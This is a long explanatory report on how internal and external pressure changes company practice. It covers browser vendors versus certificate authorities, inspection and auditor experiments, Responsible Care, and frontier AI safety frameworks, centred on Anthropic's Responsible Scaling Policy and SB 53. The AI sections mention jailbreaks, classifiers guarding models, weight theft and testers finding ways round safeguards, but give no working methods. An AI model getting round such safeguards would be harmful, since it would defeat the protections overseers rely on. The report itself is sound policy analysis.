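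In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found certificates that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, should not have issued. He found them in public logs where authorities record their certificates, so he did not need Symantec's cooperation. Engineers on Google's Chrome team investigated and concluded that Symantec had failed for years to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name, which put at least 30,000 certificates in doubt. Symantec called the claims exaggerated and said only 127 certificates had been wrongly issued.

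Google could act against Symantec despite the dispute over numbers because it did not have to prove its case in court. In 2017 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018, and Mozilla adopted a similar plan for Firefox. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the first stage took effect. The Chrome team took similar action against Entrust in June 2024, after the company made a series of errors and broke promises to improve. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates that November, and Entrust sold its certificate business the following year.

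Other certificate authorities had to change as well. From April 2018 Chrome required every new certificate to appear in the public logs that Ayer had used, which made later violations easier to catch. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months, which would have reduced the time a faulty one could do harm. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer. The whole industry adopted the limit in 2020, because authorities would have struggled to sell certificates that did not work on iPhones.

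A few dozen people at Google, Apple and Mozilla therefore regulated certificate authorities roughly as the FDA regulates drug companies, though no law gave them that power. They were insiders at companies that the authorities depended on, which gave them more leverage over Symantec than most of its own staff probably had. Little of this leverage depended on who the individual engineers were, since a colleague with the same evidence and the same browser could have made the same threat.

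Google also had little to lose by acting. It earned nothing from Symantec's certificates, website owners could buy others, and the staged withdrawal gave them time to switch. An engineer who wanted Chrome to block one of Google's own profitable products would have had a much harder time persuading the company. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so its competitors have to trust it to judge them fairly. They can check much of its evidence in the public logs, but they have no regulator to appeal to if they think the penalty is too harsh.

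## What experiments and statistical studies show about inside and outside pressure

The histories so far can show how someone changed one company's practice, but not how companies usually respond to that kind of pressure. To learn that, researchers need to compare many companies, some under pressure and some not, and have good reason to think the two groups were otherwise alike.

### Inspections and press releases

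Inspectors often go where somebody has complained or been hurt, so a simple comparison would make inspected workplaces look unusually dangerous. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which avoids this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected group had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or a company's chances of staying in business.

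This is strong evidence that an ordinary visit from an outsider makes a workplace safer. It may understate the value of inspections, because managers at the other 409 workplaces knew an inspector could come and may have been more careful as a result.

Officials can also influence companies they never visit. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending a press release to local media and trade publications whenever it fined an employer at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first fine led to a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to estimate how other workplaces responded to the publicity, and found that they broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections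 to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, because each release depended on an inspection that had found serious violations. But the comparison shows how much influence an agency can lose by not publicizing its findings.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. If so, the press releases worked partly through insiders, who learned from an outsider what to look for and demand. The American Economic Association cautions that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

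### Who pays the auditor

Governments often leave inspection to private auditors, whom the inspected company usually chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

The study took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The penalties looked severe. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

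Judging by the prices, many auditors were probably not doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. Regulators, auditors and plant managers all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's staff barely reviewed them.

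The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them followed new rules. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so managers could not choose a lenient one. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the readings showed. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

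In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings,

and averaged the results. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, put different pollutants on a common scale. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment therefore stayed at 45,000.

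To check how the old system was performing, the researchers also had the colleges measure pollution at a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. An invented reading in that range made a plant appear to comply without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard.

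Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them. Auditors with the same training and equipment reported differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone would check their work, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

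About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mostly because they released less into the water. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

The regulator's files help explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. An honest report changed a plant's behaviour only if the plant's managers expected the regulator to act on it.

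A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank by between a third and nearly a half, though they had good reasons to believe those readings were real. They also introduced several changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the money mattered. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

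Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Even so, in every other audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

### Responsible Care

The best-studied example of an industry promising to police itself is Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group that had defended CFCs in 1981, launched the programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

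All members of the association had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing.

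King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants up to 1996, using the figures on toxic releases that factories had been required to report since 1987. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product. Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same business. After joining, they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme.

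That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at how each company's performance changed as it joined or left. Few companies did either, so this was a weak test. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme reduced pollution, but less reason to think it did harm. Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if it had improved more slowly than its competitors.

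A company may join such a programme because it expects to have trouble cutting pollution and wants help. Its slow progress would then be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the programme too, but that pressure would not directly affect pollution in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana still changed with the pressure in New Jersey, the programme was the likely cause.

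Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when average pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year. Their method assumes, for example, that Dow would not apply what it learned in New Jersey to its plant in Louisiana, which is debatable. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, they found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of their calculations, and an increase of 7% to 9% in several others. They did not find in either version that the programme reduced pollution on average.

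The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop its production, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Members may therefore have adopted the parts of the codes that served their own interests. DuPont had similarly protected its workers from PFOA while the chemical contaminated its neighbours' drinking water.

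King and Lenox's study may have helped to change the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported an industry spokesman's response that the association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited their research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, two academics influenced an industry using only public data, which a law had forced companies to publish.

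From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are uncommon, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. But given the results from Gujarat, certification may well achieve little when the company hires the certifier.

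King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to check one another's safety. The institute twice showed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Nuclear companies thus knew that their peers could turn to a regulator that could order shutdowns.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record, which makes self-regulation least dependable at the companies that most need to change.

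### Risk officers, hotlines and whistleblowers

No one has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on people inside companies. Researchers cannot easily persuade banks to give some risk managers real authority and others only a title, so they compare companies that made different choices for their own reasons.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk managers, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may explain only part of the difference. Still, the finding fits the experience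 of David Graham at the FDA and Andrew Harris at Microsoft, who each found a serious danger but could not make anyone act on it.

Lower-level employees depend on someone receiving their warnings. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch examined records from a company that runs confidential reporting systems for other businesses. Companies whose employees used the systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. This suggests that when a director sees few reports, employees may have stopped reporting problems. However, better-run companies probably encourage more reports and also break fewer laws, so the systems themselves may have had a smaller effect than the results imply.

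Insiders also expose wrongdoing to the outside world. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*) traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the federal securities regulator (7%). Still, 17% is not a high share considering how many employees must have known something.

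Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. In health care, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, and an employee who reports that a company has cheated the government can receive a share of the money recovered. But among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These figures cover only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, and they leave out employees who persuaded a manager to stop a fraud early.

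### How protesters influenced German drug companies

Activists sometimes affect decisions at a company where they have no allies. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied how six German drug companies responded to a movement against genetic engineering in the 1980s. They interviewed 18 executives, scientists, lobbyists and activists, and read company documents and newspaper reports from the time.

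German companies were among the first to explore medicines made with genetically modified cells. Activists compared the technology to nuclear power and to Nazi eugenics. They did not bring about a consumer boycott or get the law they wanted, and they persuaded hardly anyone in management. Yet by the early 1990s Hoechst, one of the largest companies, had an idle $37 million plant in Frankfurt, and Bayer and BASF had moved important biotechnology work to the United States.

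The protests weakened biotechnology's supporters inside the companies. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise it. Executives who promoted the technology risked looking preoccupied with a public quarrel. Their rivals could now cite the ethical objections as a respectable argument against them. These rivals included chemists who feared that biology would make their skills obsolete and managers of chemical divisions who wanted the money for their own projects.

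Activists also caused delays by demanding hearings, filing objections and suing. In Hesse, an environment minister from the Green Party blocked Hoechst's permits until a later government restored them. Approval took at least four years for Hoechst's biotechnology plant in Frankfurt, but only a few months for Boehringer Mannheim's in conservative Bavaria. One executive told Weber and colleagues that going 50% over budget on a drug's development reduced its total return by 10%, while launching it a year late reduced the return by 30%. Activists who could delay a permit therefore had more influence on the investment than those who only made the project more expensive.

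The companies responded differently. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF also sold chemicals, so their executives compared biotechnology with safer investments in other divisions. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim concentrated on medicines and saw biotechnology as essential to their future. They kept investing and later brought new products to market. But activists also focused on the big chemical companies and were strongest in cities such as Frankfurt. Six companies are too few to separate the effect of a company's structure from the effect of how much protest it faced.

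Weber and colleagues did not study whether the technology was dangerous, and the protests did not show whether it was. Germans kept buying medicines that companies had made by genetic engineering abroad. Companies moved much of the work, along with any danger it posed, to places with less opposition.

The study is more useful for showing how outside pressure can matter without changing anyone's mind. Activists made one side of an internal argument harder to support, and people who already disagreed with that side took advantage. An engineer who wants more safety tests could presumably benefit in the same way from critics she has never met, even if her managers think the critics are wrong.

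### Disasters too rare to count

All these researchers had many events or readings to count, or at least several companies to compare. Someone studying a rare catastrophe has far less data. King and Lenox measured emissions instead of accidents partly because accidents are too rare to show much about a company.

A rough calculation shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of equal size and counts *a* injuries in one and *b* in the other. If the injuries are independent of one another, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio *b*/*a* is about

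√(1/*a* + 1/*b*).

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, if the effect is about 2.8 times as large as its standard error. To detect a 9% reduction in injuries, as inspections achieved in California, a study needs about 1,850 injuries in the uninspected group. Detecting a safety measure that halves the risk still requires about 50 events in the unprotected group. Disasters like Bhopal are too rare for researchers to test safety rules this way.

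Researchers can instead measure more common problems that usually come before a disaster, such as small leaks, overdue repairs or failed tests. But a company can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without reducing pollution, so pollution would have been a misleading measure of accident risk.

The banking study comes closest to covering a rare disaster, because it examined how banks fared in the worst financial crisis in decades. But it covers only one crisis, which hit every bank at once. A risk officer's methods may have suited the mortgage losses of 2008 and might fail in a crisis with another cause.

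The Gujarat lesson about auditors probably carries over to technological risk, because it concerns whether people accurately report what they find. Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have the same reason to please it whether they are measuring water pollution or estimating the chance of an explosion. Their work is harder to repeat when the result is an expert's judgement rather than an instrument reading, but a second team can still rerun a test or inspect the same valve, and the regulator can choose and pay both teams.

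Penalties carry over less well. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity for a bad reading, before anybody had proved an injury. When the penalty comes only after the harm, managers may discount it, as DuPont's did in Shapira and Zingales's account of the PFOA decision. A catastrophe could also cost far more than a company is worth, and liability beyond what would bankrupt the company would add little deterrence. For such risks, a regulator has to penalise failed tests or false reports before any harm occurs.

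## AI safety frameworks: from nonprofit proposal to company policy to law

Frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable models in existence, can't wait for accident statistics before judging how dangerous their next models might be. Many have instead published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply to models that have them. The idea developed around a small nonprofit in 2023. Companies adopted it within months, and California made part of it compulsory in 2025. In 2026, the first company to adopt a framework loosened its own.

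### Who proposed it

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general idea. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals and was part of a larger research centre until it became a separate nonprofit that December.

METR credits much of the content to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the research centre, although the dates alone suggest that the company had the idea first. METR also thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea. METR had also been consulting "several parties", and its footnote to those words refers to Anthropic and two politicians but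 does not specify how much the company's staff contributed.

METR wanted each company to say which test results would show that a model was too dangerous for the company's existing protections. If the company could not improve those protections quickly, it would pause development until it had. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would pause only if tests showed that a model was too dangerous for the existing protections. It expected that voluntary promises would not be enough and wanted governments to adopt similar rules later.

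METR also foresaw that a cautious company might pause while careless ones went ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could continue if it thought the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul pledged to write one. Anthropic (2026) counts its rivals' frameworks among its policy's successes. According to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. But officials were interested too. Britain's technology secretary had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech,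 and a California state senator had done so in a press release, both of which METR's article cites. Some rivals might have published a framework even without Anthropic's example, to show governments that they were doing something.

### A threshold, a test and a safeguard

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is the most fully developed example. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

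Anthropic starts with quick tests of what the model knows about biology. If the model does badly, the company can argue that the risk is low. A good result is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Anthropic therefore also supported a long laboratory trial.

A company that cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold has to apply the safeguards. Anthropic calls its safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who copied them could run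 the model without the classifiers. One of these measures limits how quickly data can leave the company's network, which makes files as large as the weights hard to steal.

Anthropic turned on these safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

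As with thalidomide, the company, here Anthropic, has to show that its product is safe. But a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, judged the evidence on thalidomide, while Anthropic designs the tests and judges the results itself.

### A public promise as an argument inside the company

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He believes that without something like it, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required strong protection. Other teams then had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and persuade partner companies to use them. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible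 Scaling Officer could remind them all that the company had publicly committed to the goal.

The commitment also discouraged people from weakening the safeguards later. Anthropic had published a report explaining how it met its standard, and when someone proposed a change, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. Employees with no authority over a product could use this argument, much as drug company staff after 1962 could warn that the FDA would reject a poor trial.

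Karnofsky helped design the policy, so he has reason to think well of it, but he describes its failures. He is unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved so much effort. He also worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect less glamorous security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

### What California made compulsory

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful models. He then convened a group of experts to propose a better approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53. Another legislative analysis, also called *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three outside groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode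 and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

The law openly builds on what companies were already doing. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send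 the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about their frameworks. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

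These duties mostly hold companies to commitments they write themselves. A company has to describe the thresholds it uses, but it can choose where to set them. It has to say how it uses outside evaluators, but the section on frameworks does not require it to use any. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the framework section of the final law does not include that requirement. That section also does not require a company to pause if its safeguards fall behind, though a commitment to pause was the central promise in METR's proposal.

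New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply.

Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions helps explain why lawmakers adopted only part of the idea. He found that lawmakers cared a great deal about whether companies could follow a safety practice without slowing the industry, so it was much easier to require something that companies already did. Anthropic and its rivals therefore made SB 53 easier to pass by publishing frameworks first. But no company had paused development under its framework, so lawmakers had no example of a pause to copy.

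### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had been adjusting its policy from the start. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged several lapses in its first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running others without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one rushed the work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 article, criticised the company for abandoning an earlier promise without drawing attention to it.

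The same month, Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the standard so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. The company reasoned that few employees could manage such a theft and that jailbreaks were the more likely danger. The reasoning may be right, but Anthropic changed the standard just as it had to meet it.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and divided the old requirements into measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did and measures it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but made protection against theft by most governments'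 hackers a recommendation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still includes a promise to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and it cannot. Neither condition is likely to be met in a close race with at least one careless company.

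In exchange, Anthropic promised a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also began publishing a "roadmap" of safety goals and grading its own progress toward them, as chemical companies had done under Responsible Care. Williams and Freund found the risk reports more informative than any structured reporting from other AI companies. California and the European Union already require companies to give regulators some of this information, but Anthropic's reports are public.

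The company also replaced its thresholds for AI that can do AI research. A model would reach the lower of the two old thresholds if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and uncomfortably subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold.

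In version 3.4, a model can cross the higher threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The alternative is for AI to double the pace of progress. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power triples and so does the efficiency with which companies use it, making a ninefold gain. Two such years bring

9 × 9 = 81

times the starting level, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. If AI speeds up research but something else slows it by the same amount, total progress stays at its old pace and does not count as doubled. Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, and the definition suits that purpose. But AI could do a great deal of the company's research before crossing it.

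### Reasons and objections

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show that risks were low but could not show that they were high either, so a pause would not have persuaded anyone else to act. Second, the American government had become more interested in competing than in regulating. Third, a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards in the old policy on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

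Karnofsky adds that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop development, perhaps for years. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. DuPont's executives had a similar incentive when they put off a study of PFOA until somebody sued, since an unwelcome result would have forced them to act.

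Competition with less careful companies explains why Anthropic did not want to pause, but not why it had let people believe that it would. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, presented responsible scaling policies as a better alternative to an immediate pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

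Anthropic's old policy did contain an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, it grew from an exception for an "extreme emergency" in 2023 to a broader one that applied if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025.

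Some critics agreed with abandoning the promise but thought Anthropic should never have made it. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy obviously unworkable and said that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively but came to favour most of the changes. They thought it better for a company to admit that it would not pause than to retain a promise it would break. Still, they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

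Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), pointed out that the change came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of its models. The dispute probably did not cause the change, because Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out. Anthropic says it would do less good for safety if it fell behind, which may be true, but falling behind would also cost its owners and staff a great deal of money. One LessWrong commenter noted that Karnofsky himself stood to gain because he is married to a co-founder of the company.

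### Could anyone have prevented the change?

Anthropic's employees could not veto changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Employees can anonymously report violations of the policy, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, but a revision approved by the board is not a violation. Employees could still have objected or threatened to resign, and the rewrite took a year of what Karnofsky calls effortful work. However, the employee with the most influence over the policy wanted to change it.

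Karnofsky had pressed companies to adopt such policies as an outsider, and he led the removal of Anthropic's promise after he joined. He says he never expected a company to pause on its own, which would mean that the company did not change his mind on this point. METR's 2023 article, which included an escape clause, gives his account some support. He had more power over the wording as an employee than METR did, because METR could recommend a policy but had no say over Anthropic's revisions.

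Outside critics could embarrass Anthropic over the change, but mostly after the board had approved it. They did win some clarifications. In April 2026 the company reworded its research threshold, which readers had found ambiguous, and stated more plainly that it could still choose to pause.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, but the law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, so it can loosen its better-known policy without necessarily changing the one that regulators enforce. To prevent the weakening, California would have had to set a minimum standard for safeguards or require companies to get someone else's consent before lowering them. Anthropic could have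 voluntarily required such consent by giving the trust a veto over changes, although the trust might have approved this one.

Keeping the old promise might also have done harm if Anthropic had continued to judge its own tests. The more a company stands to lose by declaring a model dangerous, the more reason it has to find the model safe. A strict penalty works better when someone outside the company decides whether it applies.

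### Who else could judge the tests

Anthropic's policy now requires outside experts to review a risk report only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, though the company has begun some reviews early. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for their income.

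These rules address some of the problems found in Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported more honestly when the companies they inspected neither chose nor paid them. But Anthropic still selects the reviewers, although the trust can reject its choice. Independent reviewers may also be hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends among AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviews.

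Government testers don't need those donations. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States followed with a body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano, who had supplied much of METR's original idea, joined the American body in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety. Both bodies have tested models from leading companies, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said the two bodies had found ways around their safeguards, which the companies then repaired. Anthropic had let them examine early versions of its classifiers and redesigned part of the system as a result. This is good evidence that government experts can improve a safeguard when a company gives them access, although it comes from companies that chose to cooperate and to publicise the results.

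Neither body was given the legal power to demand a model or stop its release. Karnofsky also doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on a particular company's practices, which would limit their ability to embarrass one that ignored them. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

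Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would also give outsiders more authority. Developers would have to argue that their systems were safe, and third parties, probably governments, would decide whether the arguments were good enough. Karnofsky compares this to the FDA. Members of the US Congress introduced bills in late 2026 that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December. For now, an American government tester who finds a serious flaw before a release has to persuade the company to fix it.

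## OpenAI and Anthropic: promises, resignations and dismissals

Like government testers, employees who think a frontier AI company is being careless usually have to persuade it before anything changes. Since 2023, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to persuade their companies by staying, by resigning and by working with outsiders.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test models, and they compete for it with the teams that build products. OpenAI promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

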